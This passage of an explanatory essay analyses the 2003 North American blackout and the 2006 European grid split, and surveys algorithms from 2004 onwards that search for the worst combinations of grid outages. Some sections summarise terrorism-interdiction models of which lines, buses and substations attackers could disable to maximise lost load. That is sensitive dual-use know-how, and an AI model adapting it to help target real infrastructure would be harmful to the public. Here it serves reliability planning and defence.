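The Task Force concluded from the result at 3:05 p.m. that no electrical condition before that time had caused the blackout, but it also called the area "highly vulnerable". These findings are consistent because passing a single-outage screen does not show how close the grid is to failing. To measure how close it was if Perry were lost, the investigators raised demand in the model in small steps, solving the grid's equations each time, until the equations no longer had a solution, which marks the onset of voltage collapse. With Perry running, demand in the Cleveland-Akron area could have grown by 625 MW while the voltage at Star stayed above 95 percent, but with Perry lost, it could have grown by only about 150 MW, or 2 percent. If Perry had tripped after Harding-Chamberlin, the area would have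 been close to collapse. The plant's operator called FirstEnergy several times that afternoon about low or unstable voltage, and warned at 3:46 p.m. that the unit was close to tripping.

FirstEnergy's planners had not prepared for this. In their study for the summer of 2003, they looked mainly at single outages. They assumed higher demand than occurred, but also that all transmission components would be in service and that Davis-Besse would be the only generator out. They tested one pattern of imports and exports, and accepted any voltage between 90 and 105 percent of nominal. Most neighbouring utilities set their normal minimum at 95 percent, as FirstEnergy's predecessor had done in the 1990s. The Task Force found no plan for losing Perry, although a 1998 FirstEnergy study had identified it as the most critical single loss for the Cleveland area.

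In 2000 ECAR, the regional reliability council, published a study of projected conditions for 2003 that considered multiple outages, including the loss of several lines, a whole substation or a large power station. No case overloaded a 345-kilovolt line or broke a voltage limit on the 345-kilovolt network. FirstEnergy reported some local loss of supply and some overloads that changes in generation could relieve, but no evidence of a risk of cascading.

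AEP reached a very different result. Its large transformer at South Canton, which connects to the line to Star, had been severely overloaded on eleven days in the summer of 2002. AEP then studied what would happen if the transformer failed, and extended the study to other single and multiple outages. It found that with heavy power transfers to the north, nine double outages would probably have led to a cascade and a voltage collapse across northeast Ohio. Some involved a generator and a transmission component, and others involved two transmission components.

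AEP presented these findings to FirstEnergy on 21 May 2003, twelve weeks before the blackout. According to notes of the meeting, neither company could identify a change to the grid's configuration or operating procedures that would control the flow through the South Canton transformers that summer. They agreed to pass the results to their managers and operating staff. The Task Force found no sign of the results in the FirstEnergy or ECAR planning studies and operating protocols it obtained.

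Two studies of multiple outages in the same region thus had opposite results. ECAR had compiled its members' internal studies, and the Task Force considered ECAR's work on the Cleveland area inadequate. AEP had started from heavy northward transfers and a transformer it knew was under strain. The results probably differed more because of the base cases and the limits that counted as a violation than because of the number of outages each study tried. Searching more combinations from the same assumptions would not have corrected ECAR's result.

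### The starting state

MISO's model did not start from the grid's actual state, because it still included a line that had tripped. FirstEnergy's measurements were largely correct, but its operators did not realize that the grid had changed.

The errors in the line ratings were less visible. Harding-Chamberlin failed at 44 percent of its rating because the height of a tree, not the temperature of the wire, set its actual limit that day. No rating in the model allowed for trees. FirstEnergy's emergency ratings for many lines also assumed that a breeze of 1.9 metres per second would cool the wires, but after 3 p.m. the wind in parts of the Akron area was between zero and 0.6 metres per second.

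Companies also used different emergency ratings for the same line. FirstEnergy rated Sammis-Star at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit that combines real and reactive power), while AEP, PJM and MISO used 1,076. At a flow of 1,200 megavolt-amperes, FirstEnergy's screen would have shown the line at 92 percent of its limit, and its neighbours' screens would have shown 112 percent. PJM called FirstEnergy at 3:56 p.m. to say the line was over its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm it.

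### Would a triple-outage search have flagged the three lines?

A search for worst-case combinations of outages would probably have found the loss of the three large lines, provided that it started from the grid as it was at 3:05 p.m. and included the 138-kilovolt lines. The Task Force did not run such a search, but its simulations showed Sammis-Star and five 138-kilovolt lines overloaded once all three large lines were out of service. Any program that tried this combination would have reported a serious problem.

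Someone already looking at Cleveland could have found the combination without much difficulty. If a planner had picked the 30 most important lines and generators around the city, a computer could have checked all 4,060 possible triples in about four seconds, at one millisecond each. The algorithms that researchers developed from 2004 onwards are meant for the harder case, in which nobody knows where to look.

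The cascade may not have required all three line outages. According to the simulations, returning either Harding-Chamberlin or Hanna-Juniper to service would have reduced the overloads on the 138-kilovolt network but not removed all of them, while returning both would in theory have brought every line within its emergency rating. This suggests that losing Star-South Canton and one of the other two lines was enough to cause emergency overloads. It is unknown whether losing only two lines would also have started a cascade.

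The search's result would have depended heavily on its starting point. A search run in the spring on FirstEnergy's summer model would have started with Eastlake 5 and all the capacitor banks in service. The same damage might then have required four or more outages, which a triple-outage search cannot test. The model's higher demand would have tended to reduce the number of outages needed, so the result is hard to guess.

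A planner would also have had to take the result seriously. In almost any grid, losing three of the main lines into a large city will overload something, so this triple would have been one entry on a long list. The planner would naturally then estimate how likely each entry is, but the usual calculation gives a very misleading answer.

### Five in a billion

If each line again trips once a year on average, independently of the others, a given line has a 1 in 14,600 chance of tripping in any 36-minute period, the time between the first and third losses. The chance that two given lines both trip within 36 minutes of a first failure is the square of that, or about 5 in a billion.

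This figure somewhat exaggerates the rarity, because it refers to two particular lines on one particular afternoon. If each of the 57,600 lines in the eastern grid model trips once a year and has ten important neighbours, 45 pairs of neighbours could follow each first trip. Independent failures would then produce a triple like this one somewhere in the grid about once in 80 years, though the chance for any one city would still be negligible.

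But the failures were not independent. The Task Force called FirstEnergy's failure to manage tree growth "the common cause" of the three outages. The company trimmed its corridors on a five-year cycle, as many utilities did, and all three lines crossed land where trees had grown too tall. Trees are tallest in late summer, when hot weather also raises demand and warms the wires, and the wind dropped that afternoon. The Stuart-Atlanta line, which belonged to another company, also hit a tree that day. If these conditions gave each of the two remaining lines a 1 in 10 chance of touching a tree within the 36 minutes (an invented figure), the chance of losing both would be 1 in 100, about two million times the independent estimate. The shift of load from one line to the next raised that chance further.

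FirstEnergy's outage records would not have revealed the danger. From 2001 until the blackout, Harding-Chamberlin and Star-South Canton had no sustained outages. Hanna-Juniper had six, all in 2001, and the company attributed none of them to trees. A planner who estimated probabilities from this history would have calculated a figure even lower than 5 in a billion. Inspectors on flights in spring 2003 had also noted fewer problems than in previous years, probably because the gap between a tree and a wire is hard to judge from the air.

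Planners could search over causes instead of components. They could treat "overgrown trees on the lines south of Cleveland" as a single contingency that removes several lines at once, much as European operators may list the loss of two lines on one tower as one contingency. A very small search could then have found the three lines, but only if someone had suspected the trees, and the inspection notes gave little reason to suspect them.

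### How far the model could follow the failure

The failure spread through northern Ohio mostly by overload, which an ordinary screening model includes. Such a model does not include the Zone 3 relay on the Sammis-Star line, but the line was well above its rating when it tripped. A simple program that removes overloaded lines one after another would therefore have removed it too, though for the wrong reason.

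Such a program would have gone wrong beyond Ohio, because in the Task Force's simulation the lines linking eastern Michigan to the west and north were not overloaded before they tripped. Reproducing those trips requires a model that includes relay settings and the motion of generators. The investigators built one that advanced in quarter-cycle steps, 240 per second. More than 100 volunteers helped with the investigation, according to NERC, yet when the Task Force published its report the simulation had reached only 4:10:40 p.m., before most of the generators had tripped. Nobody could have run such a model for thousands of combinations in 2003.

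A triple-outage search could therefore have predicted serious trouble in northern Ohio but not a blackout in New York City. That might have been enough for prevention, because the changes were needed around Cleveland. But missing the wider blackout would have mattered in deciding how much to spend, since a local loss of supply justifies far less spending than a blackout affecting 50 million people.

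### Could anyone have acted?

AEP's double-outage study was, in effect, a small N-2 search. Three months before the blackout, it identified northeast Ohio as an area where two outages could start a cascade. It predicted a voltage collapse rather than the actual sequence, and its results assumed heavy transfers to the north, which the Task Force found were not a cause of the blackout. The failure came after the people responsible for the area heard the result. The companies found no remedy for the summer, and FirstEnergy did not include the warning in its operating plans.

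Under the rules, FirstEnergy had 30 minutes after the loss of Harding-Chamberlin to make the grid secure again, but Hanna-Juniper tripped after 26. Operators with working alarms could have followed the rules and still not have finished by then. NERC suggested that informed operators could have considered reconnecting Harding-Chamberlin as an emergency measure after the other two lines failed. The Task Force thought this unlikely to succeed because of the trees, and its view seems more convincing. The line had short-circuited at 44 percent of its rating, and it would have had to carry more than that once the others were out.

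Disconnecting customers would have had a better chance of preventing the blackout. In the Task Force's model, cutting 500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 p.m. would have prevented the later trip of Sammis-Star, even if Star-South Canton had still hit a tree. By the time the smaller lines had failed, operators would have had to cut 1,500 MW, more than a fifth of the area's demand. The report is not quite consistent about the deadline. One passage says that cutting this much at any time before Sammis-Star tripped could have averted the blackout, but another says that by 3:46 p.m. it may already have been too late.

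An operator would have had to black out part of a city to cut even 500 MW in time, while every large line was still within its emergency rating. FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for emergencies and could disconnect only a few blocks of customers by remote control. They never declared an emergency. MISO could see even less of the problem and had no signed agreement giving it authority over FirstEnergy, although the Task Force held that MISO should have issued orders anyway.

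Some utilities avoid this decision by installing relays that disconnect customers automatically when voltage stays too low for several seconds. These relays work without a forecast of which lines will fail. The Task Force thought that relays able to cut 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the cascade, but FirstEnergy had not installed any there.

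## Algorithms that search for the worst combinations of outages, from 2004

AEP found its nine dangerous pairs of outages in northeast Ohio by starting from a transformer that its engineers already knew was under strain. From 2004 onwards, researchers published algorithms meant to find such combinations without a known starting point. Some of the algorithms measure damage by adding up unserved demand, some by looking for overloaded lines, and one by simulating how far a cascade spreads. These measures can give very different results for the same pair of outages. All the algorithms take the base case as given.

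### An attacker against an operator

One of the earliest methods came out of work on terrorism. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, set attackers who can disable a limited number of components against an operator who then makes the best use of what is left. The attackers solve

max over δ in Δ of [ min over y in Y(δ) of C(y) ]

Here δ is a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each component the attackers disable, and Δ contains every attack within their resources. The operator's choices, y, are the output of each generator and the demand to disconnect at each place. Y(δ) contains the choices that satisfy the power-flow equations and the ratings of the components that still work. C(y) is the cost of generation plus a much larger penalty for unserved demand, so the attackers are in effect maximising the load lost. If disabling each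 component takes one unit of resources and the attackers have k units, this is an N-k search.

In the 2004 tests, disabling an overhead line took one unit of the attackers' resources, a transformer took two, and a bus or a whole substation took three. The attackers could not target generators directly, but disabling a bus also cut off the generators connected to it. The model uses the linear DC power flow, so it includes line ratings but no voltages or relays.

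For any one attack, the operator's part of the problem is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly, but choosing the attack is harder. If attackers could partly disable components, the damage would be a convex, bowl-shaped function of the attack. Such a function peaks at the corners of the set of possible attacks, and a method that climbs from corner to corner can stop at a peak that is not the highest.

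In 2004 Salmeron and colleagues used a heuristic, a procedure with no proof that it finds the best answer. It computes the normal flows, gives each component a value based on the power passing through it, and picks the most valuable set that the attackers have the resources to attack. It then solves the operator's problem without that set, updates the values and repeats, never trying the same set twice. The hardest cases took about 200 seconds on a 1 GHz computer, but the two test grids had only 24 and 48 buses.

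The smaller grid had 2,850 MW of demand. With a budget of six units, cutting six lines left 1,373 MW unserved. Destroying a substation and cutting three lines left 1,258 MW unserved but did more harm over time, because in the model a line took three days to repair and a transformer took 32 days to replace.

*Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2009) added a way to limit how much damage an untried attack could do. After testing one attack, the program calculates an upper limit on the damage from every other attack. This limit is the damage just found plus the flow on each component that the other attack would newly disable. Each further test lowers some of these limits, and the program always tries the attack with the highest limit next. It stops when the worst damage found so far nearly reaches the highest remaining limit.

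The method worked on a model of a real regional grid in the United States, with more than 5,000 buses and close to 70,000 MW of demand. Runs on a laptop took up to an hour. When the attackers aimed to maximise the energy lost until repairs were complete, the attack it found was within 1 percent of the ceiling. When they aimed to maximise the power lost at peak demand, the gap averaged 6.5 percent and reached 10.9 percent. In the main test, the worst attack found for peak demand disabled six lines, three buses and a substation, and left nearly 8,400 MW unserved.

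The ceiling is valid only if losing components that carry a certain amount of power never costs customers more than that amount, and if repairing a component never makes things worse. Neither is always true. Salmeron and colleagues give the example of two parallel lines with equal impedance, one able to carry 100 MW and the other 10 MW. With only the large line in service, 100 MW can pass. With both in service, the power divides equally, so the small line's 10 MW limit restricts the total to 20 MW. They found no violation of the ceiling in thousands of iterations, which is good evidence that it holds for their test grids but doesn't prove it.

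The model also leaves out cascades, on the grounds that a cascade may last hours or days, while replacing a transformer can take months. That makes sense for sabotage but much less for an ordinary blackout, in which most equipment survives. Salmeron and Wood (2015), in *The Value of Recovery Transformers in Protecting an Electric Transmission Grid*, call it conservative to assume that the attackers know the operator's best response. It is conservative about the attackers, but the model also makes the optimistic assumption that the operator always gives that response.

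A model that assumes a perfectly informed operator would have calculated only the load that the operator had to disconnect around Cleveland and Akron after FirstEnergy lost three large lines in 2003. A search using this model could have found those three lines and still ranked their loss as a local problem.

### The fewest lines that do a given amount of damage

A planner may not know how many outages to allow for. Donde, López and colleagues (2008), in *Severe Multiple Contingency Screening in Electric Power Systems*, therefore fixed the damage and looked for the fewest lines that would cause it:

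minimise γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₘ, subject to L(γ) ≥ S

Each γ is 1 if its line is out of service and 0 otherwise. L(γ) is the least load the operator must disconnect to return the grid to a workable state, and S is the threshold the planner chooses. Only lines can be triggers. The model includes voltage and reactive power, which the linear models omit, and sets a minimum voltage. It limits the phase angle across each line but has no thermal ratings. It could therefore detect a voltage problem that the attacker-operator model cannot, but it might miss overloads like those that spread through northern Ohio.

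Donde and colleagues made the problem solvable with two changes. First, because L(γ) is the result of a minimisation, they replaced it with the equations that hold at the minimum, which merges two nested problems into one. Second, they let each γ take any value from 0 to 1, because solvers handle gradual changes far better than on-off choices. A line with γ = 0.4 is modelled as having 60 percent of its normal admittance (the inverse of impedance), although real lines are either in or out of service. A second stage then tests actual outages among only the lines that end up with a γ above zero.

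On a test grid with 30 buses and 41 lines, they set the threshold at about a quarter of demand. The solver gave 38 lines a value of zero and the three suspect lines values of 0.83, 0.99 and 1. That left 3 pairs to test instead of 820. Losing all three lines would force the operator to disconnect 28.5 percent of demand, and losing the worst pair would force it to disconnect about 15 percent. A check of every pair that does not split the grid confirmed that this pair was the worst. The solver took between 50 and 1,000 iterations, depending partly on the starting guess.

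The starting guess can also affect the answer because the equations have many local optima, and Donde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a result is the worst case. They see one advantage in the relaxation's tendency to pick out groups of lines. If losing any three of five lines would cause a blackout, a planner learns more from a list of all five than from the single worst triple.

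Bienstock and Verma (2009), in *The N-k Problem in Power Grids*, wanted proof and went back to the linear power flow to get it. Their operator can also choose which generators to run. This matters because a large generator cannot run below a minimum output, and after an outage the remaining lines may be unable to carry even that much away. A model that keeps every generator on would then report a failure that a real operator could avoid by switching one off. An attack succeeds if the operator cannot serve a chosen share of demand with any set G of running generators:

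minimise z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ, subject to t(z, G) > 1 for every G

Each z is 1 if the attacker removes the corresponding line. For a given G, t is the lowest ratio of flow to capacity that the operator can achieve on the most heavily loaded line. If t is above 1, some line will be overloaded whatever the operator does.

A grid with 17 generators has 131,072 possible sets G, so the program does not write out all the conditions at the start. It proposes the smallest attack that meets the conditions so far, then looks for a set of generators that can withstand it. If it finds one, it adds a condition that rules out that attack and often many similar attacks. If it finds none, the attack succeeds, and no smaller attack can.

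On a test grid with 118 buses and 186 lines, losing two lines could push the share of demand served below 92 percent. Getting below 88 percent required losing three lines, and getting below 84 percent required losing four. The program needed almost two hours to solve the four-line case. On an artificial grid with 204 lines, one four-line case took more than three days. That grid has about 70 million sets of four lines, and testing each one means choosing the best generators to run. At an assumed tenth of a second per test, testing them all would take 81 days.

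Bienstock and Verma observed that the problem tends to get easier when k is large, possibly because many successful attacks exist. They focused on sets of two to five lines, which they considered both realistic and difficult.

Bienstock and Verma's second model is faster and can handle larger grids, but unlike the first, it can't prove whether a successful attack exists. The attacker has a budget for raising the resistance of any line and tries to create the greatest overload, while generation and demand stay fixed. Solving the model took 10 to 18 hours on a grid with 1,368 lines, and the solver could guarantee only a local optimum. The attacks it found mostly concentrated on a few lines. Bienstock and Verma also compared the two models on a 90-line grid at six levels of line capacity. In three cases, the second model put the most resistance on exactly the three lines that the first had removed.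 In the other three, removing the second model's top three lines loaded the grid more heavily than removing the first model's three. This can happen because the first model doesn't necessarily return the most severe attack.

They also built a small grid that fails when it loses one particular line but survives the loss of any two. When a second line is also lost, power divides differently among the remaining lines, and the operator can keep every flow within its limit. A search that checked only pairs of outages would not find the failure.

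### Ruling out safe pairs

If a search covers only pairs, it can be both complete and fast. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich (2012), in *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem*, started from the outage factors that single-outage screening already computes. If a grid loses lines x and y together, the flow on another line z rises by

d(z,x) × F(x) + d(z,y) × F(y)

where F(x) = [f(x) + d(x,y) × f(y)] / [1 − d(x,y) × d(y,x)]

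and F(y) is the same with x and y exchanged. Here f(x) is the flow on x before the outage, and d(z,x) is the share of it that moves to z if x alone trips. F(x) corrects f(x) for the load that the two lost lines would have passed to each other.

The five identical Niagara lines provide a check. Each carried 300 MW in the earlier calculation and every d was 1/4, so F is 375/(15/16), or 400 MW. Each of the three surviving lines gains 100 MW from each lost line and then carries 500 MW, the expected third of the 1,500 MW total.

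Applying the formula to every pair and every remaining line would take billions of steps on a national grid. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich avoid most of them by finding, for each line, the largest share of any other line's spare capacity that its loss would use up. Suppose this share is 40 percent for x and 30 percent for y, and the correction for their effect on each other raises these to 44 and 33 percent. Losing both lines can then use up at most 77 percent of the spare capacity on any other line, even if both losses have their largest effect on the same line. The program can therefore drop the pair as safe without checking any z. Dropping pairs tightens the limits on those that remain, so the program can repeat the step and drop more.

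On a model of the Polish grid with 3,269 lines, the researchers first set aside the overloads that single outages cause on their own. Two rounds then reduced 5.3 million pairs of outages to 6,128. An exhaustive check found 524 pairs that cause overloads, all of them among the 6,128. The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of lines, as in single-outage screening, instead of with the cube.

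This is the strongest guarantee that any of these searches offers, because the method finds every overloading pair within its limits. It uses the linear power flow, considers only thermal overloads and leaves out pairs that split the grid. *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* (2013) extends the method to generator failures and keeps the guarantee. For larger sets, preliminary studies suggested big savings in time, but it remained unclear whether the computation must still grow exponentially with k.

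Some searches go beyond pairs by ranking lines instead of ruling sets out. *Toward Efficient Wide-Area Identification of Multiple Element Contingencies in Power Systems* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2021) uses outage factors to select high-impact lines and combines these with group betweenness centrality, a measure of how many of a network's shortest paths run through a given group. *Generalized Contingency Analysis Based on Graph Theory and Line Outage Distribution Factor* (Narimani, Huang and colleagues, 2022) develops a related framework. Ranking can extend a search to larger sets, but the search can miss dangerous ones because a low rank does not prove that a set is safe.

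### Starting from a blackout and working down

The algorithm in *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure* (Eppstein and Hines, 2012) starts with many more outages than a blackout requires and removes the unnecessary ones. The name comes from a procedure Stuart Kauffman outlined for finding small groups of molecules that react together. A set of 80 outages contains 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. If losing all 80 causes a blackout, a much smaller subset is probably enough to cause one, and a few dozen simulations can usually find it.

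A single run goes as follows.

1. The program draws 80 lines or transformers at random and simulates losing them all at once. If there is no blackout, it draws another 80. It rarely needs more than a few tries.

2. It draws 40 of the 80 at random and simulates losing only those. If there is no blackout, it draws a different 40 from the same 80. After 20 failures it abandons the run.

3. It repeats this step to get from 40 to 20, and then to 14, 10, 7 and 5. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (2014) uses the same schedule.

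4. It tries to remove the last outages one at a time. Suppose that A, B, C, D and E remain and only B and D matter. With A back in service the blackout still happens, so the program discards A. With B back in service there is no blackout, so B stays. The program goes on to discard C and E and reports B and D as a minimal trigger set. This step takes at most 12 simulations, because the grid already survives any single outage.

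The method finds small dangerous sets more reliably than large ones. If the 80 outages contain one dangerous pair, a random 40 of them include both members about a quarter of the time, and 20 tries almost always succeed. If they contain one dangerous set of five, each try has less than a 3 percent chance of including all five, and 20 tries succeed less than half the time.

Eppstein and Hines tested the method on a model of the Polish grid at its winter peak in 2004, with 2,896 lines and transformers and 24,600 MW of demand. They first raised 12 line limits so that no single outage could start a cascade. Their simulator uses the linear power flow and trips overloaded lines after a delay, such as five seconds for a line 50 percent above its limit. It counts a blackout when at least 10 percent of the buses lose their connection to the largest surviving island. It does not model voltage collapse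 or relays that respond to impedance.

After 735,500 successful runs they had 148,243 different minimal trigger sets.

| Outages in the set | Different sets found | Average simulations to find one | Same, by random guessing | Share missed if the search skips branches carrying under 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 336 | 151 | 12,476 | 12% |
| 3 | 25,059 | 251 | about 150,000 | 49% |
| 4 | 95,677 | 471 | unknown | 62% |
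| 5 | 27,171 | 1,884 | unknown | 83% |

A planner who left out lightly loaded lines to save time, expecting them to be harmless, would have missed most of the larger sets, as the last column shows. Many of the larger sets combine a heavily loaded line with one or more lines that carry little.

The search cannot prove that it has found every set of outages, but the share of finds that are repeats can be used to estimate how many are left. If a program has found i different sets and one in every r finds is new, the estimated total is i × r/(r − 1). With 300 sets found and one new set in every ten finds, the estimate is 333. The search found 336 pairs of an estimated 338, and the last 700,000 or so runs produced no new pair. The list of triples was also nearly complete, at 25,059 of an estimated 26,900. The lists of fours and fives were far from complete.

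The pruning step shows only that each remaining outage is necessary while the others are present. Extra outages sometimes help a grid, so a pair within a reported set of four could be enough to cause a blackout even if no three of the four are.

Random Chemistry is easier to extend to realistic models than the methods based on optimisation or pruning. Those methods depend on the form of the power-flow equations, so adding relays or voltage collapse would mean reworking the mathematics. Random Chemistry needs only a yes or no from a simulator, so a planner could replace the simple simulator with a more realistic one. The search could then be slow, however. At 151 simulations per pair, finding one pair would take about two and a half hours if each simulation took a minute.

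### Overloads that do not become cascades

Eppstein and Hines also tested how well overloads predict blackouts. They calculated the flows after each of the 4.19 million possible double outages, using a technique that Davis and Overbye had published in 2011. The calculation predicted an overload for 186,428 pairs, but only 220 of these caused a blackout in the simulator. It missed the other 116 pairs that caused blackouts, about a third of the total, because they split the grid and the technique cannot calculate flows in such cases.

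The number of false alarms is probably inflated. The grid was secure only in the sense that no single outage started a cascade. A single outage could still overload a line, and then nearly every pair that included that outage would show an overload too. Turitsyn and Kaplunovich removed such cases and were left with 524 pairs, though they used a different model of the Polish grid. The simulator may also be wrong about which overloads spread.

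The missing third is more serious because it limits the value of a guarantee about overloads. In Turitsyn and Kaplunovich's model, the few pairs that split the grid cut off only single buses, so leaving them out did little harm. In Eppstein and Hines's model, such pairs cut off at least a tenth of the grid. A screening program could detect these pairs with little computation, since the denominator in the formula becomes zero, and pass them to a simulator.

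### What a partial list is good for

Nobody can list every dangerous set of four or five outages on a large grid, but Eppstein and Hines argue that a partial list can still guide repairs because a few components appear in it so often. On the Polish grid, only 192 of the 2,896 branches belonged to any dangerous pair, and one branch belonged to 112 of the 336 dangerous pairs, so a planner could notice it without the full list. Eppstein and Hines suggest using these counts to decide which components to upgrade or maintain first, including which relays to check for hidden failures. Operators could also watch the flow on these lines more closely.

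Using the search this way does not require predicting why a line will fail. Such a list for Cleveland would not have mentioned trees, but if the three large lines had appeared on it often, FirstEnergy would have had a reason to inspect those lines and trim the trees along them first.

The results of Salmeron and colleagues support the idea up to a point. The worst attack they found on their 24-bus grid deprived customers of 557,712 megawatt-hours of electricity over the time needed for repairs. When they made the two substations in that attack invulnerable, the worst attack they could then find still deprived customers of 272,160 megawatt-hours, about half as much.

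The pattern weakens as the sets grow. The most frequent branch appeared in a third of the dangerous pairs, but no branch appeared in more than 17 percent of the dangerous triples or 6 percent of the dangerous sets of four. Almost two-thirds of all branches belonged to at least one dangerous triple. The counts also treat every set as equally likely, so a branch in a hundred sets that will almost never occur ranks above a branch in ten sets that a single storm could cause. And they describe one winter peak with every line in service. The ranking could change with different generators running or a line out for maintenance, and the planner would have to run the search again.

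Eppstein and Hines proposed repeating the search after an upgrade to see whether the list of dangerous sets had shrunk, but left that test to later work.

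## The European grid split of 4 November 2006

On 4 November 2006, the transmission operator E.ON Netz disconnected two circuits in northern Germany so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Half an hour later, the continental European grid split into three areas, and more than 15 million households lost power. The search algorithms published since 2004 look for components that fail, but the first two outages in this event were deliberate.

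The grid supplied about 450 million people in 23 countries, but no single control room ran it. Each transmission operator was responsible for its own part, and Germany alone had four. Two of E.ON Netz's neighbours were involved that evening: RWE in western Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands.

### A disconnection moved forward by three hours

On 18 September the shipyard Meyerwerft asked E.ON Netz to disconnect the Conneforde-Diele line over the River Ems at 1 a.m. on Sunday 5 November. The line had two 380-kilovolt circuits on the same towers, and the ship *Norwegian Pearl* was too tall to pass safely beneath them while they were live. E.ON Netz had disconnected the line for ships 14 times since 1995, according to the inquiry by the French energy regulator CRE, *Rapport d'enquête de la Commission de régulation de l'énergie sur la panne* (2007).

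The operators prepared carefully at first. E.ON Netz simulated the disconnection with standard planning data and found no violation of the N-1 criterion. On 27 October it provisionally approved the disconnection and informed RWE and TenneT. Their own studies showed that their grids would be heavily loaded but secure. The companies also cut the capacity available for power trades from Germany to the Netherlands by about 500 MW for the hours between midnight and 6 a.m.

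At about noon on 3 November the shipyard asked for an earlier time, 10 p.m. on 4 November, and E.ON Netz provisionally agreed. UCTE's final report gives conflicting accounts of how E.ON Netz reached this decision. One chapter describes a new analysis that found no violation, while another describes only an "empirical" evaluation, made without simulating any outages. CRE reports that E.ON Netz made no new study because the load on the grid is usually more favourable at that hour.

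The new time undid much of the preparation. Traders had already bought the capacity for the evening of 4 November, and under the auction rules the operators could no longer reduce it. At about 6 p.m. on 3 November E.ON Netz sent the other operators its forecast model for the next day. The model still had Conneforde-Diele in service at 10 p.m., so any operator that used it screened the wrong grid. E.ON Netz did not tell RWE and TenneT the new time until 7 p.m. on 4 November.

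The lack of a cut in trade probably mattered. UCTE calculated that a change of 340 MW in the exchange between Germany and the Netherlands added about 70 MW to the flow on the line that later failed first. At the same ratio, 500 MW less trade would have reduced the flow on that line by about 100 MW, assuming traders would otherwise have used the full capacity.

### Two ends of one line

At 9:29 p.m. E.ON Netz calculated the flows on its grid and found none above its limit. Its staff then judged, without running a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion after the Conneforde-Diele line was disconnected. RWE did simulate outages with that line out of service and found its own grid secure. E.ON Netz opened the line's two circuits at 9:38 and 9:39 p.m.

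The power shifted to lines farther south. Two of them, Elsen-Twistetal and Elsen-Bechterdissen, immediately set off alarms at E.ON Netz. The company's rules allowed flows up to 25 percent above the alarm level for a limited time, so the dispatchers did not act yet. A third line, Landesbergen-Wehrendorf, which connects E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's, gained more than 600 MW. The two companies had set the protection at their ends of the line very differently.

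| | Landesbergen (E.ON Netz) | Wehrendorf (RWE) |
|---|---|---|
| Current the line can carry continuously | 2,000 A | 2,000 A |
| Alarm | 1,000 A and 2,000 A | 1,795 A |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550 A for up to an hour | 1,995 A |
| Relay trips the line | 3,000 A | 2,100 A |

The same current flows through both ends of a line, so the line trips at the lower of the settings at its two ends. At 9:41 p.m., when RWE telephoned E.ON Netz about its limit, the line was carrying about 1,780 A. That was 59 percent of the trip setting at Landesbergen but 85 percent of the setting at Wehrendorf. RWE's relay was set to trip the line only 5 percent above its continuous capacity, which left almost no room for the temporary overloads that E.ON Netz's rules allowed.

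E.ON Netz said afterwards that its dispatchers did not know the Wehrendorf settings. RWE said it had sent them, most recently in September 2003, as part of a regular exchange among the German operators. According to *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007), by the European energy regulators' group ERGEG, RWE also mentioned a limit of 1,990 A in the call at 9:41 p.m. UCTE says the information about the relay came in one of three later calls, between 9:46 and 9:52 p.m. In either case, the dispatchers did not use the figure. The setting was on record, so a shared model could have included it.

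From 10:02 to 10:10 p.m., the flow on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line rose by another 130 MW. UCTE attributes about 70 MW of this to the exchange with the Netherlands and about 30 MW to three power stations raising their output. Trading and generation schedules change on the hour, so a rise just after 10 p.m. was ordinary. ERGEG found nothing in the data to support E.ON Netz's claim that the changes in flow were unforeseeable.

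### A remedy with the opposite effect

At 10:08 p.m. RWE asked E.ON Netz to act urgently, and E.ON Netz decided to couple two busbars at the Landesbergen substation. A busbar is a heavy conductor that connects several lines, and Landesbergen normally ran its two separately. The dispatchers expected the coupling to reduce the current on the line by about 80 A, reasoning that a more closely connected grid generally spreads power more evenly. They did not simulate the coupling, and in the rush they did not consult RWE.

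Operators coupled the busbars at 10:10:11 p.m. Two seconds later, the relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line at 2,120 A. In UCTE's simulation, the coupling raised the line's current by 67 A.

The linear power-flow model, in which the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends, explains how this can happen. Separate busbars can have different angles, and coupling them brings both to an angle between the two. This raises the angle at the lower busbar, so a line that starts there has a larger angle difference and carries more power. In this model, Landesbergen-Wehrendorf must have started from the busbar with the lower angle. Which busbar that is can easily be calculated by computer but is hard for a dispatcher to guess.

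UCTE did not count the coupling as a cause, because the grid was already insecure, and the numbers support this. The line carried roughly 2,050 A just before the coupling (2,120 A minus 67 A). If the coupling had worked as intended, the line would still have carried about 1,970 A, well above RWE's alarm threshold. If the dispatchers had done nothing and the flow had kept rising at the same rate, the line would have tripped about two minutes later.

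### From one line to three grids

The loss of Landesbergen-Wehrendorf overloaded a 220-kilovolt line near Bielefeld, which tripped two seconds later. Bechterdissen-Elsen tripped four seconds after that, followed by two circuits farther south. Eight more lines in southern Germany tripped at 10:10:27 p.m. Lines in Austria, Croatia and Hungary followed almost at once, and by 10:10:29 p.m. the grid had split into three parts.

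The first lines tripped because their current stayed above a relay's limit for a few seconds. Each loss weakened the connection between east and west and widened the phase angle between them, until the two sides fell out of step. Voltage then dropped sharply along the boundary, and relays there tripped immediately because the low voltage resembled a fault. UCTE believes this fast separation prevented damage to equipment.

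| Area | Imbalance after the split | Most extreme frequency (normal: 50 Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| West, from Portugal to western Germany | about 9,000 MW too little generation | about 49.0 Hz |
| North-east, including Poland and eastern Germany | more than 10,000 MW too much | about 51.4 Hz |
| South-east, including Greece and Romania | about 800 MW too little | about 49.7 Hz |

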